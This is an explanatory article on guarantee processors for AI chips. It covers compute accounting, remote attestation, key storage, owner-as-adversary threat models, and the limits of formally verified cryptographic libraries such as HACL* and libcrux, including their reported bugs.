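# Verified cryptography and formally analysed attestation in processors that govern AI chips

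## What a guarantee processor does and which keys it relies on

A guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor attached to an AI chip. It checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules and signs statements about compliance that a regulator or foreign government can check remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding such processors to advanced AI chips under the name flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The original idea came from David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors, and an earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described a secure processor whose compliance firmware several parties would renew by joint signature. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the 2025 report and two sequels. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and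 Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses between states.

In the design, the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that reveals tampering or responds to it. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read, encrypt and authenticate whatever goes in or out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate detection circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key with which the device signs its claims. An optional further response blows many microscopic fuses, which permanently ruins the AI chip.

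The proposal addresses the lack of trust between rival states, which might both accept a limit on training large models if each could check that the other complied. An inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would expose technical secrets, and there is no third party that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve this with software alone, because they prove that a computation had some property without revealing the data. IFP, a think tank in Washington, calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argues for new hardware instead.

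Take a limit on training compute, which regulators count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run. Petrie and Aarne sketch how guarantee processors could keep the count across many chips:

1. Each chip goes through a power cycle that clears its memory. Its guarantee processor picks a new session identifier and sets that session's counter to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log of sessions and counts in front of the data.
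3. The receiving processor adds any session missing from its own log and, for sessions already there, keeps the higher count.
4. When the developer exports the model, the processor signs a statement of the total, or only a statement that the total lies below the limit.

Separate counts prevent double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations, a second adds 1,000, and the result returns to the first, a single running total would count the first chip's work twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. The log stays manageable, at about 30 megabytes for a million sources. The obvious way to cheat is to disguise the results of an earlier run as training data. Petrie and Aarne would block this by requiring outside data to be either held back, perhaps for months, or approved by an auditor.

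A statement of this kind concerns work already done, so an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough. Inspectors who find a broken seal know which chips to distrust. For a promise about the future ("this chip will train nothing above the limit"), the processor must be able to stop the chip, and a break-in must disable the chip before its owner can bypass the processor. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional and leave open who would set the rules. The options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

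The processor could be a block on the AI chip's own die, a separate chiplet beside it, or a replacement for the network card that connects servers. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising option for a developer without the chipmaker's help. They name open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that one enclosed processor, though easier to harden physically, is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks throughout each chip.

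### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip on sale appears to contain a guarantee processor. Nvidia's chips do have small processors that handle security and housekeeping. Petrie and Aarne cite a figure of 10 to 40 such cores on each GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip). Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, but its design is proprietary and it does many other jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that leading AI chips lack a hardware security module, a dedicated component for guarding keys.

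Customers can get monitoring with some attestation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service gathers data through a program on the host server. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also checks cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and that its configuration matches a reference. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will now require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install it. The service can help establish where a chip is but cannot enforce anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia describes the software as strictly observational, with no kill switch.

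The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe is also modest. It measures the chip's power draw from outside at high resolution, which may help identify the type of workload but falls well short of a processor on the data path. They wanted deployment at scale by 2027, yet they estimate that hardware built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Changing the designs would take one to four years, and the new generation would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one at the frontier. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting might take two to four years if integration is easy. Either way, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none.

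The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling AI chips to China, is the closest thing to a legal mandate. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. It allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also qualify. Exporters could therefore comply without a new processor.

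Even the feasibility of tracking is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which is based only on conversations.

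### The cryptography behind a signed statement

Suppose an official abroad receives a file with the sentence "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train". Several layers of cryptography have to work before she has reason to believe it.

The simplest cryptographic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Anyone can compute a hash without a key. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash (the best general attack on SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts), so the short string can stand in for megabytes of firmware. A hash alone does not show who produced the file, since an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash.

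Two devices that share a secret key *k* can do better with a message authentication code. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) over the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This is fast, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. That is acceptable between two guarantee processors, but it means a tag cannot prove to an outsider who sent the message. AES-GCM, the method Petrie and Aarne suggest for traffic between chips, both encrypts a message and produces such a tag. They estimate that covering all traffic on the fast links of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. That is a noticeable overhead for a system that they would like to add only 1 to 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, though dedicated circuits might reduce it.

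With public-key signatures, the signer keeps a private key *sk* and uses it to sign a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) to check whether the signature is valid, but *pk* doesn't let them produce one. The official abroad can now check the sentence about FLOP, provided she knows that *pk* belongs to a real guarantee processor.

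A certificate fills that gap. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. If the manufacturer signs it, the official needs to know only the manufacturer's public key beforehand. Petrie and Aarne also consider a lookup table of device keys. For use between states, each party that monitors the factory would publish its own table, and outsiders could compare them.

All this shows which device signed. It leaves open what firmware the device was running, and altered firmware could sign any total its author liked. Secure boot deals with the problem at start-up: code fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the next piece of code and runs it only if the signature is valid, and that piece does the same for its successor. Measured boot keeps a record instead of refusing. Each stage hashes the next one and folds the result into a register *R* that software can extend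 but cannot overwrite:

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ H(code))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which the pieces ran. A chip can use both methods, the first to block unapproved code and the second to let others find out what ran.

The official gets the record through remote attestation. She sends the device a nonce, a random number used only once. The device returns the nonce, the register *R* and its claim, with a signature over all three: Sign(*sk*, nonce ‖ *R* ‖ claim). She checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares *R* with the value that approved firmware should give. Because flexHEG firmware would be open source, she could in principle compile it and work out that value herself. Without the nonce, a chip's owner could record one valid response, install different firmware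 and replay the recording indefinitely.

The checks described so far do not prevent a rollback, in which someone installs old firmware to bring back a known flaw or escape a newer rule. A signature does not expire on its own, so the old version stays validly signed after a later one repairs the flaw. Devices with rollback protection keep a version number in secure memory and reject firmware with a lower number.

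### Which keys there are and where they live

Five kinds of key do this work.

| Key | Where it lives | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | In the chip's fuses, or regenerated from physical properties of the hardware | Serves as the source of the device's other long-term keys | Secrecy |
| Attestation key | Inside the guarantee processor | Signs statements about identity, firmware and state | Secrecy |
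| Session keys | In the encryption circuits of the communicating devices, for one session | Encrypt and authenticate traffic between devices | Secrecy at both ends |
| Update signing keys | Off the chip, with the parties entitled to approve firmware or rule changes | Sign updates | Secrecy in each holder's hands |
| Public verification keys | On the chip | Check signatures on firmware and updates | Protection against alteration |

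Session keys require the most complex setup. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, every guarantee processor generates a random AES-GCM key, encrypts it with the public keys of the devices that may receive its data, and sends it to them. The recipients decrypt it and load it into their circuits. Each device therefore also holds a private key for decryption, which needs the same protection as the attestation key. If the manufacturer issues certificates, it must also protect its certifying key, which is kept off the chip, because a thief could use it to certify guarantee processors that do not exist.

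The last column of the table shows what kind of storage each value needs. The public verification keys can be published without harm, but an owner who can overwrite one with his own key can sign his own firmware, and secure boot will accept it. The start-up code, the minimum version number, the current rules, the boot record and the clock also need protection from changes. An attacker gains little by reading them but may gain a great deal by changing them. All these values can be stored in memory that an attacker can read under a microscope, as long as he cannot rewrite it. Such memory is unsuitable for the device secret, which must stay unreadable.

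Some short-lived values also need care. AES-GCM uses a nonce with every message, which may be public but must never repeat under the same key, since a single repeat can let an attacker forge messages. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, draws a random number for each signature. That number must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key from the signature. Petrie and Aarne therefore list a secure random number generator among the things a guarantee processor needs.

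### The owner as adversary

The owner of an AI chip may be the attacker, whereas most device security assumes that the owner wants the device to be secure. Such an owner has physical access to the chip, years to study it and spare chips to practise on. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of these attackers by what they are willing to let others see.

A covert adversary cheats only if it can stay hidden. A company under domestic regulation is the less capable kind. The risk of whistleblowers means it can tell only a few trusted employees, and random inspections limit physical tampering to a handful of chips that it can report as lost. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, suggests how large a company's effort can be. A state bound by a treaty may also be covert, but it can assign hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design or manufacture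 the device, which would have given it the chance to plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that gives way to one particular laser attack.

An overt adversary is a state that has decided to break the rules openly. Broken seals and failed inspections no longer deter it, and it might assign thousands of experts to the attack. The expense and effort of attacking each chip still restrain it. Stealing a model's weights may take only one compromised device, but escaping a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions. Physical attacks need equipment and time for each chip, and some attempts fail. Exploiting a firmware bug on a million chips takes little more effort than on one, which is a large part of the case for verified code in the guarantee processor.

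Petrie and Aarne worry that a state that helps make the rules could hide a back door in the system and use it to sabotage other countries' chips. An open design is meant to make that harder.

It is uncertain how well the hardware can resist attacks by its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interview in which one hardware security expert recalled that researchers had broken every hardware security module they got hold of. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that nation-states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They don't require perfect security, only that cheating be a net loss for most actors.

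### Proofs about code and proofs about protocols

Formal verification means stating mathematically what a system should do and having a computer check a proof that it does it. Two kinds of proof apply to a guarantee processor, and they establish different things.

A proof about code applies to a particular program. For a hash routine, it might establish that the output matches the published standard for every possible input, and that the routine never accesses memory outside its bounds. A further proof can show that running time does not depend on secret data, which matters because an attacker could otherwise learn about a key by timing the routine. These proofs assume that the specification is right, that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes, and usually that the compiler is correct. An attacker with physical access to the chip can make the assumption about the processor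 false. Petrie and Aarne describe how a voltage glitch, timed to the signature check in secure boot, can make the processor run correct code incorrectly and accept an invalid signature.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, known as davidad, said that HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, had shown that people can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain". This claim does not cover glitches, and even in software, this kind of proof excludes only the faults that its specification rules out.

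A proof about a protocol covers the exchange of messages, regardless of which program sends them. Such proofs usually use a symbolic model, which treats hashes, signatures and encryption as perfect and lets the attacker read, block, alter and invent messages on the network. For attestation, the modeller might prove that whenever the verifier accepts a claim from device D for a given nonce, D signed that claim for that nonce earlier, unless the attacker has D's private key. The modeller can also add a key-reveal rule, which gives the attacker a specific key, and check which guarantees still hold.

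The proof of the protocol and the proof of the code cannot replace each other. If the attestation protocol omits the nonce, replayed answers will pass even if every line of code has a proof. If the protocol is right but a malformed message can overrun a buffer, the attestation key may leak through a flaw that the symbolic model does not include. Both proofs also assume that the key stays secret. If a thief copies it to a laptop, a verified signing routine will produce equally valid signatures there.

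## Choosing a verified cryptographic library and finding where its proofs end

A team building a guarantee processor would normally take its hash, encryption and signature routines from an existing library. Ordinary libraries have a poor record. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, Bernstein (2026) cites 312 vulnerability announcements in eight widely used cryptographic libraries between 2010 and 2020, about 27 per cent of which concerned the cryptography itself. In three of the libraries, a vulnerability stayed exploitable for about five years on average, which is a long time if the library is used in every AI chip of a generation.

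HACL* is a cryptographic library whose code comes with machine-checked proofs. Researchers at Inria in France, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University built it. Firefox and Linux use code from it, as does DICE*, verified start-up code that derives a device's keys.

### From a published standard to C code

The researchers first write a specification by translating a published standard into mathematics in F*, a programming language in which a function's type can include logical statements about its inputs and outputs. Because the specification doesn't need to be fast, it uses whole numbers of any size and defines addition modulo *p* as (*a* + *b*) mod *p*.

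The programmers write the fast version separately in Low*, a subset of F* limited to features that C also has, such as fixed-width integers and arrays at known places in memory. Each function has a contract that states what must hold before a call and what will hold afterwards. F* turns the contract into formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. If Z3 cannot prove a formula, F* rejects the function, and the programmer has to fix the code or add steps to the proof.

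The contracts establish memory safety (the program accesses only its own memory), functional correctness (it produces the specified output for every permitted input) and secret independence. Secret independence is a set of rules for source code, intended to keep timing from revealing anything about a key. Two runs that differ only in their secrets must take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, and the code may not use a secret in an instruction whose duration depends on its operands, such as division.

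F* enforces these rules through types. Secret numbers have their own type and cannot be compared, divided or used as array indices, so code that branches on a key fails type checking. These checks do not cover leaks through power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

After the proofs pass, a tool called KaRaMeL removes them and translates the Low* code into C, which an ordinary compiler turns into machine instructions. Some algorithms also have verified assembly code for Intel processors, written in a separate language called Vale.

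A missed carry shows what functional correctness adds to testing. The signature scheme Ed25519 calculates modulo *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A number *x* below 2²⁵⁵ does not fit into one machine word, so a program may split it into four words of 64 bits:

*x* = *x*₀ + 2⁶⁴*x*₁ + 2¹²⁸*x*₂ + 2¹⁹²*x*₃

Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by *p*, programs often remove an overflow at the top and add 19 at the bottom. Suppose a programmer adds 19 to *x*₀ and forgets that *x*₀ can overflow too. The result is right unless *x*₀ is one of the 19 largest values a word can hold, in which case it wraps round to a small number and the result is too low by 2⁶⁴. With random inputs this happens about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A machine running a million tests a second would need about 30,000 years to hit it, but an attacker who can influence the number may be able to trigger it much sooner.

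F* must prove that the code returns *x* + 19 for every *x* below 2²⁵⁵. The code actually returns *x* + 19 − 2⁶⁴*c*, where *c* is 1 if the lowest word overflowed and 0 otherwise. The proof fails because *c* can be 1, for example when *x*₀ = 2⁶⁴ − 1. Once the programmer adds the carry to *x*₁, that word can overflow too, and then so can *x*₂, but *x*₃ cannot, because *x* < 2²⁵⁵ means that *x*₃ is below 2⁶³. The bound on *x* becomes part of the contract. Every verified caller must be proved to respect it, but nothing checks callers outside the verified code.

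### Where HACL*'s bugs have been

Most of HACL*'s problems have arisen at the boundary of its proofs. Bhargavan, who helped to lead the project, describes its record in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). The library has 245,000 lines of verified F*, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. KaRaMeL adds 1,800 lines of hand-written C stubs, which connect the generated code to a particular platform and make up little more than 1 per cent of the C code. In nine years of use, the team twice found an error in a specification and had to change the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles byte order, when they ran the library on a platform that the project did not test.

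This is encouraging about the proofs, but the exception matters for a guarantee processor. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open designs Petrie and Aarne suggest as starting points, use small RISC-V cores, while Firefox mostly runs on Intel and Arm chips. Anyone building on these designs would be working in the conditions where users have found the stub bugs, and would have to test the stubs on the actual core.

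Bhargavan also lists what a user must trust, which includes the F* tool, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and any system library that the code calls. A compiler can introduce faults into a program even if its source code has been proved. For example, a comment in Firefox's directory of verified cryptography, viewable on Searchfox, warns that GCC versions before 5.5 wrongly optimise certain instructions. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* holds that a proof confines an attacker to side channels and to the gap between the specification and the world. This is right about the proved source code, but not necessarily about the compiled program.

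### Timing leaks that the compiler introduces

Compilers are a bigger problem for secret independence than for correctness. Suppose a program must pick *a* or *b* depending on a secret bit. Careful code builds a mask *m*, all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and computes (*a* AND *m*) OR (*b* AND NOT *m*). The processor then executes the same instructions in both cases. An optimising compiler may replace this with a conditional jump, which gives the same answer and can be faster. The C language allows this because it doesn't specify how long a calculation takes, but the secret bit now affects the running time.

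The source-level check is still worth having. Bhargavan (2025) reports in the talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that his team discovered a leak called KyberSlash while verifying its own Rust code for Kyber, a post-quantum encryption scheme now standardised as ML-KEM. Widely used Kyber programs divided numbers that depended on secrets, and on some processors the time a division takes varies with the number. Verified code instead finds the remainder modulo 3329 by Barrett reduction, which multiplies by a precomputed constant and shifts the result. Cryspen's *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* uses Barrett reduction as a first example, with a contract that requires a result between −3329 and 3329 that leaves the same remainder as the input. Bhargavan also warns that the check does not prevent leaks introduced by a compiler.

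One remedy is to verify the assembly code directly, so that the proofs don't depend on a C compiler. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an ML-KEM program in assembly with proofs of correctness and of protection against timing attacks. It runs as fast as unverified code optimised for the same platform. But the code uses AVX2, an instruction set found on Intel and AMD processors, so a RISC-V guarantee processor would need new code and new proofs. CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, is a partial alternative because its standard theorem covers what the program computes but not how long it takes.

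### Thirteen bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs

HACL* has no ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. Many developers who need it look to libcrux, a newer library written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors. Libcrux combines HACL* code translated into Rust, with hand-written code around it, and new code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Cryspen, a company Bhargavan co-founded, maintains libcrux and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key.

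*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen bugs in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them. He works at Symbolic Software, an audit firm that has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so both his firm and the company, which he calls CE Labs, have a commercial interest in the dispute.

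The bugs in unverified code are mostly simple mistakes. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter supplied the nonce for each encrypted message. After about 4.3 billion messages, it returned to zero and began repeating old nonces. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that test builds would have stopped with an error, while release builds carried on silently. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in the Rust community's vulnerability database, rates the bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10. A mistake like this would badly expose guarantee processors that encrypt traffic between chips with AES-GCM. At a million messages a second, such a counter runs out in about 72 minutes.

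In libcrux, a fallback routine for processors without certain SHA-3 instructions passed the wrong arguments, so the same seed produced different keys on different machines. Another bug, involving byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Kobeissi sorts the bugs into five types of failure. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises them:

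1. Processor-specific instructions behave differently from the model in the proofs. The SHA-3 fallback is an example.
2. Code that calls a verified routine leaves out a check or mishandles an error. In one case the verified decryption routine correctly reported a bad message, and the unverified wrapper crashed the program instead of passing the error on.
3. The specification is consistent but lacks a rule that real applications need, such as a ban on altering a valid signature into a second valid one.
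4. Code that joins verified parts into a complete function uses the wrong variable or does things in the wrong order.
5. The specification or the proof is itself wrong.

Two of the bugs affect the check that a guarantee processor would run on its firmware. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, **z**, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. The standard's limit for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, is 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) shows that the libcrux verifier used 262,066, because its code had a 2 where the signing code has a 1. The encoding cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The other bug was in the code that decodes the hint, another part of the signature, which compared the previous row's count with the maximum instead of the current row's.

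Symbolic Software warns that a malicious firmware image could pass libcrux's check and fail everyone else's. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27359 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) confirms that the limit was wrong. Bernstein does not count either of these bugs as severe, because he reserves that term for bugs that let an attacker quickly forge signatures on messages of his choice. His judgement seems right for ordinary secure boot, since no one has shown how an outsider without the signing key could exploit them. They would matter more under a treaty, because a state that holds an update signing key could produce a signature that chips accept and foreign auditors' software rejects. The two sides would then disagree about whether an update was valid.

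RustSec (2026) published an advisory in May about a later, similar bug in libcrux's AVX2 code, which could accept a crafted invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. Version 0.0.9 fixes it.

### Four errors in specifications and proofs

The other four errors are more instructive because they are in the part of libcrux that is supposed to provide the assurance. Three of them concern ML-KEM, and the simplest is a wrong rounding constant. ML-KEM compresses numbers modulo 3329 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, the standard multiplies by 3329, adds 2^(*d*−1) so that the division rounds correctly, and divides by 2^*d*. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports that libcrux's specification added 1664 whatever the value of *d*. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0, though the Rust code is correct.

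A proof that this code matches this specification should have failed, but it never ran. The build files put the relevant module on a list of modules to "admit", so F* accepted its claims without checking them. Admitting modules also hid an encryption specification that left out a required transformation, and a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into one bit. Cryspen's status file listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the module's source file gave its status as "Lax".

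The fourth error is in the ML-DSA proofs for AVX2 processors, where a definition of multiplication computes *x* · *x* instead of *x* · *y*. Running every proof would not have revealed it, because the statements about this function are axioms, which F* accepts without proof. Symbolic Software explains that the solver uses only these axioms, not the faulty definition, and the axioms describe ordinary multiplication. A proof that relies on them alone could therefore still be correct for a real processor, so Symbolic Software's account does not support its conclusion that every proof built on them is worthless. However, a proof that also used the definition could derive a contradiction, and from that any statement, true or false.

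On 12 February 2026 Bhargavan wrote in his essay for Cryspen that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and nobody had publicly reported one by then. Kobeissi had submitted the first version of his paper on 5 February, alongside a post about bugs in unverified code. After reading Bhargavan's statement, Symbolic Software looked for errors in the specifications and proofs. It published the three ML-KEM errors within days and the fourth error on 19 February. The first version of the paper therefore did not cover these four errors. Kobeissi covered them in a major rewrite, probably between 19 February and 25 March, when flyingpenguin updated *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which already gave the total of thirteen. Kobeissi revised the paper sixteen times, most recently on 25 June.

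Whether the four errors refute Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" means. None of the errors made a program compute a wrong result, so his claim holds if it refers to running code whose proofs F* has checked. But by that definition, much less of libcrux is verified than its documentation implied. The build files mark 27 of the ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding, but accept the top-level code for generating keys, signing and verifying without checking its proofs. For ML-KEM, flyingpenguin, citing the paper, reports that F* checks the proofs of 58.4 per cent of the deployed code. Bhargavan did write that not all of libcrux is verified. He also wrote that every change must pass verification again before it enters the repository, which is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's finding that no automated build turns on the slowest proofs.

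Cryspen has since accepted most of the practical criticism. According to Symbolic Software (2026), it first closed four proposed fixes. On 4 March it merged corrections for the two ML-DSA verifier bugs and credited their discoverer. Cryspen's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), an advisory for hpke-rs last changed on 25 March, credits Kobeissi by name. The blog flyingpenguin, which firmly sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had reported the SHA-3 problem in 2025, told The Register that the nonce bug seemed valid but criticised how Kobeissi had pursued the matter. Cryspen apparently has not published a detailed answer on the four specification and proof errors.

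Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon suggests that much of this is avoidable. Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, also has verified parts, and he finds the same types of failure there. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states openly that its proofs cover only portions of the library, runs them automatically on every code change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform. This is better practice, but it does not make the whole library free of bugs. Rogers's *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* describes vulnerabilities that an AI analyser found in AWS-LC and its companion library s2n-tls.

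### When the proof concerns a different program

HACL* generates its C code from the verified program. For its newer algorithms, libcrux instead starts with ordinary Rust code. A tool called hax translates this code into F* for the proofs, while the Rust compiler builds the program that runs. If hax translates the code incorrectly, the proofs are about a different program from the one that runs.

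Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examines the 35 stages of this translation and finds several places where the F* model can differ from the Rust code. He demonstrates them with five small programs he wrote, not with bugs found in libcrux, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* gives the details. ChaCha20, an encryption method, rotates words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The F* library behind hax declares that a rotation takes a number and returns a number, but doesn't specify which number it returns, so a version of the cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would pass the same proof. The F* model also stops the program when a sum is too large for its type, while Rust's release builds let the sum wrap round and continue.

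The most worrying of the five uses hax's *assume* command, which makes F* accept a statement without proof. Kobeissi's program sets a bit that it should clear in a signing key, then assumes that the bit is clear. F* can prove anything from this contradiction, so every later check in the function succeeds. Tests that sign a message and verify the signature also pass.

For most libraries, the concern is carelessness. But a guarantee processor may run code contributed by a state that wants a hidden weakness, and that state could conceal one behind a false assumption because the proof tool would still report success. An auditor can find the assumptions with a text search, but has to know to look for them. Symbolic Software does credit hax with real verification of code that has bounded loops and explicit limits on its arithmetic.

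### Which post-quantum signature to use

A guarantee processor designed now may still be in use when quantum computers can break Ed25519 and ECDSA. The key that checks its first piece of firmware may be fixed in silicon, so the designers have to choose a post-quantum scheme early. The three main candidates for signing firmware all have published standards. The security of ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA and LMS depend only on the security of a hash function.

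| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Main difficulty | Verified code in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Complex arithmetic and encoding | Apple's corecrypto; parts of libcrux |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Large signatures, slow signing | Apparently none in wide use |
| LMS, for 1,024 signatures | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | The signer must never reuse a one-time key | Apparently none in wide use |

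For ML-DSA, the strongest option may be Apple's corecrypto. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* announces implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with proofs that they match the published standards. For SLH-DSA and LMS, a builder could start from HACL*'s verified hash functions. The surrounding code, which mostly applies the hash repeatedly and combines the results in a tree, would still need a proof, but it is much simpler than the code for ML-DSA.

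The choice depends on whether the chip has to check signatures or make them. Checking firmware requires only public values, so timing leaks are harmless, but the code must be right the first time because nobody can patch code fixed in silicon. This favours the hash-based schemes. LMS has the smallest signatures of the three in this form, but each of its one-time keys may sign only once. If a signer restores an old backup and reuses a one-time key, an attacker who sees both signatures may be able to forge a third. An organisation that signs a few updates a year on dedicated hardware can keep track of which keys it has used. If several states sign jointly, each of them must do this. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures are more than five times as long.

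Attestation is different because the chip itself signs, and signs often. LMS is a poor fit, since a chip that lost count of its used keys in a power failure could reuse one. SLH-DSA is slow on a small processor. That leaves ML-DSA, but a tiny mistake in its signing code can leak the private key, as Bernstein demonstrates. To sign, the program computes **z** = *c***s** + **y**, where **s** is secret, *c* is public and **y** is a fresh random mask that hides *c***s**. Suppose a copying error gives each pair of neighbouring numbers in **y** the same value. Anyone can then subtract one neighbour from the other in **z**, which cancels the mask and leaves an equation about **s**. Each of the four polynomials in **s** has 256 unknown numbers, and one signature supplies 128 such equations for each polynomial, so two signatures supply as many equations as unknowns.

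Given two signatures from the faulty code, Bernstein's program takes one second on one laptop core to recover enough of the key to forge a signature on any message. Signatures from the faulty code verify normally, so testing it by exchanging signatures with a correct program does not reveal the bug. Both official programs for Dilithium, ML-DSA's predecessor, had this bug in 2017. A proof that the signing code matches the standard would rule out the bug, but libcrux's top-level signing code was outside the library's verification boundary.

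Bernstein therefore wants devices to sign twice, with Ed25519 and with ML-DSA, and verifiers to accept only if both signatures are valid. He estimates that attackers will be able to break far fewer such pairs than single ML-DSA keys, even for years after the first quantum attack. One opponent he quotes thinks double signatures will only slow the transition. That objection is weaker for a guarantee processor, which has a verified Ed25519 available in HACL* and no large installed base to convert. The processor could sensibly use a hash-based scheme for firmware and the double signature for attestation. It would then need three signature schemes, even though it is supposed to be small enough to audit.

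### How to audit a library

Kobeissi proposes a four-step audit that checks the boundary of the verified code, the specification, whether the proofs run and whether the documentation is accurate. According to Red Sky Alliance, it needs only a text editor and command-line tools. For a guarantee processor, the audit must also cover the compiler and the binary.

1. **List which modules have proofs.** Start from the functions that the firmware will call, such as "verify this signature", and follow every call downwards. Mark each function as proved, admitted or never given a specification. In libcrux, the build files' list of admitted modules and the label "lax" in the source give most of the answer. A verified multiplication routine is little comfort if the function that accepts or rejects firmware has no proof.

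2. **Compare the specification with the standard.** Check each constant, bound and transformation against the published text, and run the standard's test values through the specification itself where it is executable. Expanding zero would have exposed the wrong constant in ML-KEM immediately. Then search for axioms and assumptions, and ask someone other than their author to justify each one. Write down the preconditions too, because the firmware's unverified code has to meet them.

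3. **Run the proofs.** Do it from a fresh copy of the source, with every admission switched off, and confirm that the project's automated build does the same on every change. It helps to put a deliberate error into a supposedly verified function. If the build still succeeds, nothing was checking that function. Compare the outcome with what the documentation promises.

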